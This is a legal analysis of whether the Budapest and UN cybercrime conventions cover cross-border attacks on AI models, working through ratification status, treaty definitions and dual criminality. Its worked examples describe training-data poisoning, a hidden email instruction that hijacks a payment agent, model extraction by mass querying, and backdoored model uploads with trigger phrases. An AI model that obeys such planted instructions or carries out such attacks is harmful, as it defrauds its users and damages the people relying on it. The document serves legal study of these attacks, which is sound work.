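# Do international cybercrime treaties cover attacks on AI models across borders?

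## The attacks, and how a cybercrime treaty works

Two treaties set common rules against computer crime for states around the world. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, opened the older one, the Convention on Cybercrime, for signature in Budapest on 23 November 2001. Most lawyers call it the Budapest Convention. States outside Europe can join it, and by 2024 it had 76 parties, according to Digital Watch's *Comparative analysis*. The UN General Assembly adopted the other treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime (the UN convention), on 24 December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It enters into force once 40 states have become parties, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime.

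Both treaties list acts that states must make criminal, and none of these offences mentions artificial intelligence. The omission is weak evidence that they exclude attacks on AI models, because the Budapest drafters chose technology-neutral language so that the offences could apply to later inventions. The *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the Council of Europe's article-by-article commentary, explains this choice. The report is not binding, and its opening note states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it is still the best evidence of what the drafters meant. Since the UN negotiators took over much of the Budapest wording, lawyers will probably also consult the report when interpreting the UN convention, though with caution because it was written about a different treaty.

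### Three ways to attack a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts using training data until they turn inputs into useful outputs. *Poisoning* means corrupting the training data or the weights so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a bank in Portugal is training a model to spot fraudulent payments and keeps its training records on rented servers in Japan. Someone in Brazil logs in with a stolen password and relabels several thousand fraudulent payments as honest. After the next training run, the model treats payments of that type as honest. The attacker has changed data in Japan and caused harm in Portugal without taking or deleting any records. A more patient attacker could avoid the servers and plant the false records on a public website from which the bank collects data.

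*Agent hijacking* leaves the model unchanged. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as email, a browser or a payment account, and an agent that reads email or web pages takes in text from strangers. NIST, the US standards institute, describes hijacking as a type of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions into material the agent may read and the agent then takes harmful actions its user never intended. Suppose a wholesaler in Canada has an agent, running on servers in the United States, that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. A person in Norway sends an email with a hidden instruction to pay a new bank account, and the agent pays. The attacker has misused the power over the mailbox and bank account that the wholesaler gave the agent for another purpose, but has stolen no password and altered no file.

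*Extraction* means obtaining a model without permission. Suppose a developer in France keeps a model's weights on servers in Finland, and a competitor in Australia wants them. The competitor could break into the servers and download the file. It could also open ordinary customer accounts, ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and it is a routine technique when done with the owner's permission. Either way, the French developer still has its model, unchanged, and loses only exclusive control of it.

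*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on AI models by the property the attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. The Budapest Convention groups its core offences under a nearly identical list, the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of computer data and systems. This resemblance can mislead, because the heading describes what the drafters wanted to protect, while a court needs one of the specific acts listed beneath it. An attack can damage a model's integrity even if no one has done quite what the article describes.

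*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written by consultants and academics for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, draws a distinction that helps to predict where that will happen. It counts a weakness as specific to AI if it exists only because machine learning is involved, and as an ordinary software weakness if it would be there anyway. On that test, the stolen password in the bank's case and the break-in at the Finnish servers exploit ordinary weaknesses, of a kind the treaty drafters knew well. The doctored website, the email to the agent and the copying by questions exploit weaknesses specific to AI. Most of the legal difficulty arises because the attacker in these three cases may never break into anything.

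### What states promise one another

Both treaties require countries to create offences in national law, rather than making conduct criminal directly. In the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), a current edition of the Budapest text, the article for each relevant offence begins by saying that each party "shall adopt such legislative and other measures as may be necessary" to make the conduct an offence in its own law. The UN text, reproduced in full in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), uses the same wording. If police in Brazil arrest the person who relabelled the bank's data, the charge will be under a national statute, which a national court will interpret. Article 21(8) of the UN convention expressly leaves the description of offences and defences to domestic law.

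Whether a treaty "covers" an attack is therefore a question about states' obligations to one another. If the attack has every element of a treaty offence, each party must have a law that punishes it, unless that party has used an option to narrow the offence. If an element is missing, a party may still punish the attack, because the Council of Europe describes the list of offences as a minimum, but other parties don't have to do the same. States may also leave out petty misconduct. They don't need a statute about AI, and they don't need a new statute for forgery and fraud if their existing offences already apply to the conduct.

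Besides enacting offences, states must give their authorities powers over electronic evidence (Articles 16 to 21 of the Budapest Convention, 25 to 30 of the UN convention). Authorities must be able to order people to preserve data before it disappears and to hand it over, and to search systems and seize what they find. They must also be able to collect traffic data (a communication's origin, destination, time and size) in real time, and to intercept content in serious cases. With a few exceptions, these powers apply to any crime that leaves electronic evidence. In the bank's case, useful evidence would include the login records in Japan and an older copy of the training data, which an expert could compare with the altered copy.

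States must also help each other. A party to the Budapest Convention can ask for help with electronic evidence of any crime, but Digital Watch points out that the UN convention's duty to share evidence covers only the convention's own offences and other crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. If an attack on a model falls outside the listed offences, a country that punishes it with a shorter maximum sentence would therefore have no claim to evidence under the UN convention.

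### "Intentionally" and "without right"

Two conditions run through all the offences that bear on AI models. The offender must act intentionally, and must act without right.

The Council of Europe records that the drafters left the exact meaning of intention to national law. A contractor who uploads a mislabelled dataset by mistake commits none of the treaty offences. The case is harder when a person hides instructions on a public web page, accepting that some agent may obey them but targeting no particular agent or victim. Some legal systems treat knowingly accepting a likely result as a form of intention and others call it recklessness, so the same act could meet the treaty condition in one country and fail it in another. Some offences also require a further purpose, such as an intention to gain in the case of fraud.

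Administrators, engineers and police officers enter systems, alter data and intercept traffic every day, so the treaties criminalise these acts only when they are done "without right". According to the commentary, conduct is without right if the person has no authority for it, whether from legislation, an official or court decision, a contract or someone's consent, or if no established defence, excuse or justification covers it. The defences it names include self-defence and necessity. It adds that legitimate and common commercial practices should not be criminalised, and gives examples for each offence. If a system's owner authorises a test, the tester's access is rightful, which is the starting point for most security research. Anyone who puts up a public website consents to any other web user visiting it.

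The phrase takes its meaning from context, and states decide how to build the exemptions into their own law. This leaves room for argument over AI services, where the attacker is often a paying customer. The competitor in Australia has a right to query the French model because it has bought access. If the contract forbids training a rival on the answers, a prosecutor can argue that doing so exceeded the competitor's contractual authority. The defence can reply that a breach of contract is ordinarily a matter for a civil court, and that the commentary does not make every such breach a crime. I expect courts in different countries to disagree on this.

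### The seven offences

Seven offences in the texts published by the Council of Europe and the Council of the European Union are relevant to attacks on AI models. The UN convention uses the terms "information and communications technology system" and "electronic data" where the Budapest Convention uses "computer system" and "computer data"; the table uses "system" and "data" for both. Each act in the table is an offence only if it is also committed without right.

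| Offence | Budapest | UN | The act | Mental element | Conditions a state may add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Art. 2 | Art. 7 | Gaining access to all or any part of a system | Intention | Breach of a security measure; intent to obtain data, or other dishonest intent (UN: or criminal intent); a system connected to another system |
| Illegal interception | Art. 3 | Art. 8 | Intercepting, by technical means, non-public transmissions of data to, from or within a system | Intention | Dishonest intent (UN: or criminal intent); a system connected to another system |
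| Data interference | Art. 4 | Art. 9 | Damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data | Intention | Serious harm |
| System interference | Art. 5 | Art. 10 | Seriously hindering a system's functioning by inputting, transmitting, damaging, deleting, deteriorating, altering or suppressing data | Intention, including intent to hinder seriously | None, but each state sets the threshold for "serious" |
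| Misuse of devices | Art. 6 | Art. 11 | Making, selling, procuring, importing, distributing or possessing a tool designed or adapted primarily for the four offences above, or a password or similar access data (UN: also obtaining them) | Intention, plus intent that someone use the item for one of those four offences | Budapest only: possession of a minimum number of items. Both: a reservation excluding everything except the sale, distribution or making available of passwords and access data |
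| Computer-related forgery | Art. 7 | Art. 12 | Inputting, altering, deleting or suppressing data so as to produce inauthentic data | Intention, plus intent that others treat the data as authentic for legal purposes | Intent to defraud or similar dishonest intent (UN: or criminal intent) |
| Computer-related fraud (UN: theft or fraud) | Art. 8 | Art. 13 | Causing another person to lose property by manipulating data or interfering with a system (UN: also by deceiving a person through a system) | Intention, plus fraudulent or dishonest intent to gain without right | None |

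Several of these words have a narrower or wider meaning than they seem. In the Council of Europe's commentary, *access* means entering a system or part of it. Merely sending an email or a file to a system does not count, so the email from Norway is not illegal access just because it arrived. *Interception* can take place inside a single computer, and "non-public" describes the transmission, so secretly capturing publicly available information can still qualify. *Alteration* means modifying existing data, but under the commentary, inputting malicious code, such as viruses, is also data interference.

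The threshold for system interference is higher. The drafters had in mind data sent in such a form, size or frequency that the owner can no longer use the system properly, as when a flood of traffic brings down a website. A model that gives wrong answers on one subject but runs normally on every other does not fit that description well. For forgery, authenticity concerns at a minimum who issued the data, regardless of whether the contents are true. A false label in a training set is therefore not automatically a forged one, although states may extend the offence to the genuineness of the contents. Fraud requires the victim to suffer a direct loss of property, which includes intangible things with an economic value.

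After long debate, the drafters chose to cover only tools designed or adapted *primarily* for an offence, which will usually exclude dual-use programs. Prosecutors would have found it almost impossible to prove that a tool was made exclusively for crime, while a ban on every tool a criminal might use would have covered ordinary software.

The last column of the table exists because states disagreed about how much to punish. Some objected to criminalising mere intrusion when it created no danger or uncovered a security hole. Under Articles 40 and 42 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), a state that wants an extra condition must notify the Council of Europe in writing when it signs or joins, and it can make no reservations beyond those listed. A prosecutor can therefore look up a party's choices. Under the UN convention, a state "may require" serious harm without making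 a reservation, but under the Council of Europe convention it must make one to add that condition.

The two treaties treat failed attacks differently. The Budapest Convention requires states to punish attempted interception, data interference, system interference, forgery and fraud, though states may opt out. It does not require them to punish attempted access or attempted misuse of devices. Article 19 of the UN convention makes punishing attempts optional for every offence. If the Canadian wholesaler's agent had ignored the hidden instruction, only some parties could prosecute the sender for attempted fraud. Both treaties, however, require states to punish anyone who intentionally helps commit an offence that is completed.

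### Dual criminality

The optional conditions matter across borders because of dual criminality, the rule that a state may refuse help or extradition unless the conduct is a crime in both states. States agree on common offences partly to make this requirement easier to meet.

Under Article 25(5) of the Budapest Convention and Article 35(3) of the UN convention, it doesn't matter if one state calls the act fraud and the other calls it data interference, as long as the conduct is a crime in both. The Council of Europe urges states to apply this test flexibly, but the test still fails if the conduct is a crime in only one of them. Suppose Portugal asks for evidence about the attacker who planted false records on a public website, and the requested state punishes data interference only if it causes serious harm. If the bank caught the error before losing any money, the act may not be a crime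 there, even though both states have carried out the treaty faithfully. Portugal would then have to show that the same facts fit some other offence in the requested state's law.

The test for extradition is stricter. Article 24 of the Council of Europe treaty requires that the offence carry a maximum sentence of at least one year in both states, unless another extradition arrangement between them sets a different minimum. The threshold applies to the maximum in the statute, regardless of the sentence the offender might receive. The drafters added it because some states punish illegal access and data interference with quite short terms. Article 37 of the UN convention also requires that the offence be punishable in both states, but leaves any minimum penalty to domestic law and existing treaties. It also lets a state extradite without dual criminality if that state's own law allows it.

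States have more discretion over requests for evidence. Under Article 40(8) of the UN convention, a state may refuse or agree to help when dual criminality is absent, and it may refuse requests in trivial cases. Under the Budapest Convention, the grounds for refusal generally depend on the requested state's law and its other assistance treaties.

Both treaties make an exception to dual criminality for requests to preserve stored data, because the data can disappear while the two states' laws are being compared. A state that receives such a request may not demand dual criminality for the treaty offences. For other offences, it can reserve the right to refuse if it has reason to believe that the condition could not be met at the time of disclosure. This distinction could decide the French developer's case. If copying a model through questions counts as a treaty offence, Australia would have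 to preserve the competitor's records on request, but if it doesn't, a state with such a reservation could refuse to preserve them.

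## Checking which treaty binds and whether it protects AI systems

A prosecutor can rely on a treaty offence abroad only if the treaty is in force for both the state requesting help and the state receiving the request. As of December 2026, the Budapest Convention is in force for 82 states and the UN convention for none.

### The Budapest Convention: 84 parties

The Budapest Convention had 82 parties at the start of June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seychelles joined in September and Kazakhstan in October, bringing the total to 84. The convention takes effect for new parties after at least three months, so it will bind Seychelles from 1 January 2027 and Kazakhstan from 1 February. If police in Portugal traced the attack on the bank's training records to Kazakhstan in December 2026, they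 could not yet use the convention there.

A state outside the Council of Europe generally needs an invitation to join the convention. In June, thirteen states held invitations, including South Korea, Mexico and Malaysia. Ireland and South Africa have signed the convention but not ratified it. Joining the convention does not make a state a party to the Second Protocol, a separate treaty on electronic evidence that had only four parties in June.

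### The UN convention: three ratifications out of 40

Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatures and three ratifications as of 4 December. Tennant, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports 72 signatures at the Hanoi ceremony in October 2025, and the United Nations Treaty Collection, the UN's official record, listed 79 by July 2026. Ratification has been slower. Qatar ratified in February 2026 and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April, according to the convention's entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*.

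States can sign the convention until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC. After that, a state that has not signed can still join in one step by acceding. Under Article 65, reproduced by the United Nations Treaty Collection, the convention enters into force on the ninetieth day after the fortieth state deposits its ratification or equivalent document. The European Union may join in its own name, but its ratification is not counted in addition to those of its members. Even if the 37 states still needed all ratified on 31 December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone until 31 March 2027. Propp points out that national legislatures move slowly.

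Until then, a signature has little practical effect. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it does not yet have to create any offence, preserve any data or answer any request.

The early ratifications show how much one party's choices can matter for AI. Azerbaijan declared that it will punish illegal access only if the offender breaches a security measure, and does so to obtain data or with some other dishonest or criminal intent. It will punish data interference only if serious harm results. Someone who relabelled a few records on an AI company's training server that was open to the internet might therefore commit neither offence in Azerbaijan. Vietnam declared that the convention has no direct effect in its legal system, so prosecutors there will need a Vietnamese statute. All three states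 also rejected Article 63(2), under which an unresolved dispute about the treaty's meaning could go to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice. If two of them disagreed about whether a model's weights count as data, neither could use that article to get a ruling.

States have not yet agreed on how to run the convention. A UN committee met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 to write rules of procedure for the Conference of the States Parties, which will review how states apply the treaty, but it failed to agree on them. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the dispute centres on Rules 16 and 17, which govern participation by non-governmental groups. States disagree about how long an observer's accreditation should last, when observers may speak and whether they may refer to the situation in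 a particular country. A proposal from Mexico became the basis for further talks.

The deadlock does not delay entry into force, which depends only on ratifications. But AI developers and security researchers would take part in the Conference as non-governmental participants, and they are the most likely to know when a national law punishes honest testing or misses a real attack. A rule against naming countries would make it much harder for them to present that evidence.

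### Where the largest powers stand

The table combines the Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* with the UN records and Propp's count.

| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Party | Not signed |
| China | Not a party | Signed October 2025, not ratified |
| Russia | Not a party | Signed October 2025, not ratified |
| India | Not a party | Signed September 2026, not ratified |
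| European Union | Observer on the Convention Committee; 26 of 27 member states are parties, and Ireland has only signed | Signed October 2025, not ratified; about two-thirds of member states have signed |

Some of these positions may change soon. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reported that the UN convention would go to the Russian parliament for ratification by the end of 2026, with reservations whose extent was not yet known. India signed the convention on 25 September, in the same week as twelve other states, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. China is neither a party to the Budapest Convention nor an observer, and has consistently backed Russia's proposals for a UN alternative, according to EU Cyber Direct, a project on European cyber diplomacy.

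A treaty applies between two states only if both are parties to it. All nine countries in the bank, wholesaler and model-copying examples are parties to the Budapest Convention, so its duties apply in all three. But if the person who sent the hidden instruction to the Canadian wholesaler's agent had been in India instead of Norway, Canada would have no claim on India under either treaty. India is not a party to the Budapest Convention, and although both countries have signed the UN convention, neither has ratified it. If both ratify it and it enters into force, Canada will have a claim on India, but the United States, where the agent's servers are, still won't.

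The same gap exists between the United States and China, which together have most of the leading AI developers. Neither cybercrime treaty binds both countries, and the UN convention cannot do so unless the United States joins. American and Chinese prosecutors have to rely on other agreements between their governments or ask for help as a courtesy. China and Russia could eventually use the UN convention with each other. A French prosecutor can use the Budapest Convention with the United States now, but not with Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters. France and Ireland can use EU instruments instead.

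India can still punish the sender under its own law, but Canada has no treaty right to expect India to have a matching offence or preserve the records.

Some pairs of states will eventually belong to both treaties. Article 60 of the UN convention lets states keep using other agreements they have made on the same subjects. A Portuguese prosecutor requesting evidence from Brazil could therefore still use the Budapest Convention, and would often prefer it because its duty to share evidence is wider.

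### Is a hosted model a computer system?

Once a treaty binds both states, the prosecutor has to show that the treaty protects the attacker's target. Article 1 of the Council of Europe convention defines a computer system as any device, or group of interconnected or related devices, at least one of which processes data automatically under a program. Article 2 of the UN convention defines an "information and communications technology system" in nearly the same way, but the device must also gather and store electronic data.

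A hosted model, one that runs on servers and answers users over a network, fits both definitions. When a customer sends a question to the French developer's model, software on the servers turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through calculations, and turns the result back into text. The servers are devices, and they do this without a person intervening at each step, which is what the Budapest drafters' commentary means by "automatic". They also gather the questions and store the weights, which satisfies the extra words in the UN definition.

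The definition requires a device to process data under a program, and the software that performs a model's calculations is an ordinary program. A court can accept this without deciding whether the weights are themselves a program. A defence lawyer might object that nobody programmed the model's answers, because training produces the rules by which it replies and often no one can explain a particular reply. But the definition doesn't require a programmer to have foreseen the output.

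Because the definition applies to devices, a prosecutor should say that the attacker interfered with "the servers on which the bank trains its model" rather than with "the model", which leaves the system unclear. This matters most for agents. The wholesaler's agent runs on a provider's servers, reads a mailbox on other machines and sends orders to a bank's computers. A court could treat these as one group of interconnected devices, but the commentary describes a network as a connection between two or more systems, which suggests that a court should usually treat them as separate systems. Each has its own operator, and permission to use one does not extend to the others. A prosecutor who treats the whole arrangement as "the AI system" may lose track of whose permission the attacker lacked.

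The definition of a computer system doesn't depend on size or location, so a phone that runs a small model without an internet connection qualifies too. In 2012, the Convention Committee, where the parties to the Budapest Convention discuss how to apply it, published a Guidance Note that applied the definition to smartphones and tablets, which barely existed, if at all, when the drafters wrote the definition.

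### Are weights, training data, prompts and memory computer data?

Under the Budapest Convention, computer data means facts, information or concepts recorded in any form that a computer system can process, and the definition expressly includes programs. The UN definition of "electronic data" differs only in what it calls the system.

Training data fits the definition of data most easily. The Portuguese bank's records represent payments, and each label represents a judgement that a payment was honest or fraudulent. A false label is still data because the definition doesn't require data to be true. It also doesn't require data to be secret, valuable or owned by the victim, so a copy of a public web page in a training set counts as much as a confidential bank record.

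Showing that weights meet the definition takes slightly more argument. Training adjusts the weights together so that they hold information about patterns in the training data. One could object that weights are only settings in a machine, because nobody can point to the fact or concept that a single weight, such as 0.013, represents. This objection is weak because the definition does not require a human to be able to read the information, and a compressed photograph is also unreadable number by number. A second argument is that weights, together with the software that runs them, make a computer perform a function, and the definition includes programs that do so. Prosecutors should lead with the first argument, because a weights file on its own contains numbers and not necessarily any instructions that a computer can execute.

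A prompt is the text, image or sound that a user or developer gives a model, and in digital form it is computer data. The standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation are also data, as is the hidden sentence in the email from Norway. An agent's memory also counts, whether it is a transcript of the current task, notes saved for later tasks, or a database of old documents stored as lists of numbers for searching. The definition sets no minimum storage time, so it includes text that a server holds for only a few seconds while the model generates a reply.

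Information becomes computer data when it enters the machine. Suppose someone holds up a printed sign with an instruction for a delivery robot whose camera feeds an AI model. The camera's image of the sign is computer data, but the sign itself is not, because a computer cannot process ink on cardboard directly. Similarly, a spoken command becomes computer data when a microphone digitises it. A paper archive that a company intends to scan for training is not yet computer data, so burning it may be a crime but is not data interference.

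### A model file that nobody is running

Stored old versions of models, backup copies and weights published for download are computer data, since they are suitable for processing even when no computer is processing them. A stored file is not a computer system, because it is not a device. A portable drive that holds the file is probably not a computer system either. Article 19 of the Budapest Convention, on searches, mentions computer systems and storage media separately, which suggests that the drafters did not regard a passive storage medium as a system.

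Which offences protect the file then depends on where it is. If the French developer keeps an unused model on a server in Finland, anyone who enters the server without right has still accessed a computer system. If an employee leaves the model on a portable drive in a café and a stranger copies it using their own laptop, the stranger hasn't accessed any of the developer's systems, so a prosecutor would have to look to trade-secret or property law. If the stranger alters the weights on the drive before returning it, the prosecutor could charge data interference, because that offence protects data wherever it is stored.

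The offence of system interference does not fit the alteration of an idle model file, because there is no functioning system to hinder. If a company later loads the altered file and the model disrupts its servers, the offence may apply, but the prosecutor will have to link the alteration to the disruption and prove that the attacker intended the disruption. A person who downloads published weights with permission and changes them has altered only that copy, which most licences allow. Replacing the original on the publisher's site is different because it interferes with other people's data.

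### The Convention Committee's study of AI

In December 2024 the Convention Committee set up a working group to study cybercrime, electronic evidence and AI. Its mandate, the Council of Europe's *Working group on artificial intelligence Terms of Reference* (2026), called for a mapping study of existing law and practice, with options for further action. The group was to consider offences committed against AI systems and by means of them, and whether current criminal law, including the Budapest Convention, applies. It was also to examine how police use AI in investigations and which safeguards for human rights, evidence and jurisdiction apply.

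The mandate uses the definition of an AI system from the Council of Europe's separate treaty on AI. That treaty defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The term "machine-based" makes this definition similar to the Budapest Convention's definition of a computer system. It also supports the distinction between a running model and a stored file, which infers nothing until a machine runs it.

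The Council of Europe's *T-CY Working Group on artificial intelligence* (2025) lists experts from 15 countries, including Argentina, Belgium, Cameroon, France, Norway and Spain, who worked with members of the Cybercrime Convention Committee's bureau. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan were not among the 15, although all three are parties to the convention. Gareth Sansom of Canada chaired the group at first, and Claudio Peguero of the Dominican Republic had taken over by June 2026. The group met in closed session but could hold public hearings and consult outsiders. The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) records that a draft of the group's study existed by June 2026, and that the Committee invited members and observers to send comments and examples by 10 July. The Committee extended the group's mandate to the end of October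 so that the final study could go to the next plenary.

The Committee approved the study in October 2026. It found that AI systems are computer systems, which supports the reading above and removes one argument that a defendant or a reluctant government might have made. The study also covers poisoning, prompt injection and model theft. For those attacks, the classification is not enough to establish an offence, because a prosecutor must still prove every element.

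The mandate listed Guidance Notes and a record of countries' experiences as examples of what the group might recommend. A Guidance Note is a short document in which the Committee explains how existing articles apply to a particular problem. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Plenaries* lists 2013 notes on botnets (networks of hijacked computers), identity theft and new forms of malware, a 2014 note on spam and a 2019 note on election interference. In each note, the Committee applied offences defined in 2001 to a newer problem without amending the treaty.

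A mapping study does not always lead to such a note. After its study of cyberviolence, the Committee adopted a recommendation that led to an online tool, according to the Council of Europe. In June 2026 it adopted a study on virtual assets, such as cryptocurrency, and asked its bureau to propose next steps. A lack of money may also slow the work on AI, because the project that supports the Committee's meetings had funding only until January 2027. In June the Committee was appealing for voluntary contributions.

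### What legal weight the study has

Mapping studies and Guidance Notes do not bind states or courts. Article 46 of the Budapest Convention provides for the parties to consult one another about using and implementing the treaty, but it does not let them change the treaty's meaning by committee decision.

A Guidance Note still carries more weight than a study. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the standard rules for interpreting treaties, an interpreter takes into account later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and later practice that establishes such an agreement. The Committee consists of representatives of all the parties and presents its Guidance Notes as their common understanding, so a prosecutor can plausibly cite a note as evidence of agreement. A defendant could reply that government representatives who adopted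 a non-binding text did not mean to settle the law. A mapping study is harder to cite as evidence of agreement, because a government can approve a survey as useful without accepting every legal conclusion in it.

In a criminal trial, the national statute takes precedence. A Portuguese court deciding whether the bank's training servers were an "information system" under Portuguese law could cite the study to support a reading that the statute's words already allow, but not to fill a gap in the statute. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits punishment without law, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that courts may not extend an offence by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage.

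The study will probably influence requests for help more than verdicts. An official in Japan who receives Portugal's request may never have handled an attack on training data. If the Committee has already described AI systems as computer systems, the official has less reason to doubt that the conduct is a crime in both countries and can proceed to preserve the login records.

The Committee has no authority over the UN convention, so a lawyer could cite its study there only as a persuasive reading of similar words. China, Russia and India are not parties to the Budapest Convention and would be free to ignore the study. Anjum and Abdalla reach a compatible conclusion from the UN text. While urging restraint over a proposed protocol with new offences, they argue that the convention's terms are technologically neutral, so it can apply to emerging technologies when the conduct has the elements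 of an offence. In June the Council of Europe committee called for states to implement the two treaties consistently. The Conference of the States Parties, the UN body that could make the same call, cannot begin its work until 37 more states ratify the UN convention.

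## Testing a poisoning attack against the offences

An attacker can poison a model by breaking into the developer's systems, uploading a tampered file to a repository where developers share models and datasets, or publishing material on their own website and waiting for a crawler (a program that copies web pages in bulk) to collect it. All three methods can produce the same faulty model, but they differ legally because the treaties define each offence by what the attacker does to a system or to data. Someone who only publishes a web page does very little directly to either.

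The table assumes that the attacker acts intentionally and that the state has added no optional conditions.

| | Breaking in | Uploading under one's own account | Publishing on one's own website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Met | Not met, unless the file later lets the attacker into a system | Not met, with the same exception |
| Data interference | Met | Arguable if the file works like a Trojan horse | Doubtful, but stronger if the material changes an existing model |
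| System interference | Doubtful unless the owner can no longer use the system properly | Doubtful for the same reason | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Forgery | Doubtful, because the data must serve a legal purpose | Possible if the uploader poses as another publisher | Not met unless the site poses as someone else's |

### Breaking in to change data or weights

The person in Brazil who used a stolen password to enter the Portuguese bank's servers in Japan committed illegal access. If a state requires the breach of a security measure, using a stolen password will usually meet that requirement. A requirement of intent to obtain data is harder to meet, because a poisoner wants to change the records and may have no interest in reading them. The prosecutor would then need a statute that accepts another dishonest intent.

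Data interference fits just as well. The Council of Europe's commentary explains "damaging" and "deteriorating" as negative changes to the integrity or information content of data. Replacing a true label with a false one is such a change, and so is editing a model's weights directly. If the intruder had added several thousand invented payments and left the bank's own records alone, the database would still have changed without the bank's consent, though the defence could argue that all the original data survived.

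An investigator can prove this kind of alteration by comparing copies of the dataset. *FALC* (2026) proposes a life-cycle model for forensic work on AI. It assigns poisoning to the data-preparation stage if the attacker altered the dataset after the developer acquired it, and calls for investigators to ask how the data changed. If the data was already poisoned when the developer acquired it, the developer's earliest and latest copies match, so comparing them does not reveal the poisoning.

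System interference is harder to establish in the bank's case because the servers keep running and the model keeps scoring payments. A prosecutor could cite the drafters' statement that they kept the text neutral so that it could protect all kinds of functions, and argue that a fraud detector that lets fraud through isn't functioning properly. But the hindering must be serious, and the attacker must intend to hinder the system seriously. Someone who wants one type of fraudulent payment to pass would prefer everything else to work normally so that the bank doesn't notice.

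Sabotage of a medical system would be a better case. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which other researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset and changed the recommended doses for a tenth of the patients by 359%. A hospital couldn't safely use such a system, even if the computers running it worked properly.

For forgery, the stolen account matters more than the false label, because a label entered through an employee's account deceives others about who issued the data. The attacker must also intend others to act on it "for legal purposes", which the commentary extends to legal transactions and legally relevant documents. A label that the bank uses only for training hardly qualifies. If the bank also consults the record when deciding whether to refund a customer, the label has a legal use, but the prosecutor must still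 prove that the attacker had that use in mind.

### Uploading a tampered model or dataset

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account and replaces its model commits the same offences as the intruder at the bank, but against the publisher and the repository. Altering a model while someone downloads it is also data interference. Siva Kumar and colleagues consider that attack a straightforward violation of US law.

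The harder case involves no break-in. Suppose someone downloads an openly licensed model, retrains it to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and uploads the result from their own account under a reassuring name. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase a trigger.

This uploader has not gained illegal access to the repository, because any account holder can upload files there. If the terms of service prohibit malicious files, a prosecutor could argue that the uploader exceeded a contractual permission, but the uploader still entered only the part of the system open to every user. The uploader has not entered the downloader's system either. If sending someone a file is not access, offering one for download isn't either. The answer changes if the file contains hidden code that runs when the file is opened and lets the attacker in, but that is ordinary malware,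 whether or not the file also contains a model.

Data interference is more arguable. The uploader was entitled to alter their own copy, and the downloader had no earlier version for anyone to damage. The prosecutor's best argument is that the commentary treats malicious code, such as Trojan horses, as data interference. A Trojan horse is a harmful program that looks useful, and victims often install it themselves. The victim's decision to download a file therefore can't be enough to take the case outside the offence.

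The defence can respond that a Trojan horse usually changes other data on the victim's machine, whereas a model that gives bad answers changes nothing, and that a file of weights may contain no code. This argument is fairly strong for a chatbot with a hidden bias, but weaker for a model that the downloader connects to tools, because a backdoor could then make it delete or overwrite files.

Forgery becomes plausible if the uploader poses as a well-known developer. The Council of Europe's *T-CY Guidance Notes* (2019), a compilation of the Convention Committee's notes, call phishing possibly the most common form of computer-related forgery and give as an example a bank's forged web page, which a fake model page resembles. However, the note on phishing describes inauthentic data that people act upon "as if it were authentic" and omits the treaty's words "for legal purposes". A cautious prosecutor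 would address that element by pointing to the licence on the page, which purports to grant legal permission in the real developer's name. An uploader who uses their own name and lies about the file's quality has not committed forgery under the minimum definition.

### Publishing material for a crawler to collect

A person who poisons a model through their own website doesn't enter anyone else's system, because the victim's crawler collects the text from the site. Unless the site impersonates someone, the text also comes from the person it appears to come from. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely mainly on data interference, and show that the person altered or damaged the victim's own data by offering data that the victim chose to collect.

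The crawler copies the web page, the developer's software adds the copy to a training set, and the training run adjusts the weights, producing the faulty model. The attacker might have altered either the training set or the weights.

The argument about the training set is weak because adding a document leaves the others unchanged, and the developer's copy of the new page is accurate. The wording of the offences also favours the defence. Article 5 of the Budapest Convention, on system interference, includes "inputting" and "transmitting" data, and the articles on forgery and fraud include "input". Article 4, on data interference, includes none of these words. Articles 9 and 10 of the UN convention differ in the same way, in the text published by the Council of the European Union. The drafters evidently knew how to refer to feeding data into a system, but for data interference they required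 that data be damaged, deleted, deteriorated, altered or suppressed. The prosecutor can reply that the commentary treats the input of malicious code as alteration, but a misleading web page is not obviously code.

The argument about the weights is better, but it depends on how the developer trains. If the developer updates a working model with newly collected pages, the poison makes existing weights worse, which is close to the commentary's description of damage. If the developer trains a new model from scratch, the weights begin as random numbers, so there is no sound version to damage, and the attacker has instead caused the developer to make a defective product. This distinction follows from the commentary's definition of alteration as the modification of *existing* data, although it seems odd for criminal liability to depend on the victim's training method.

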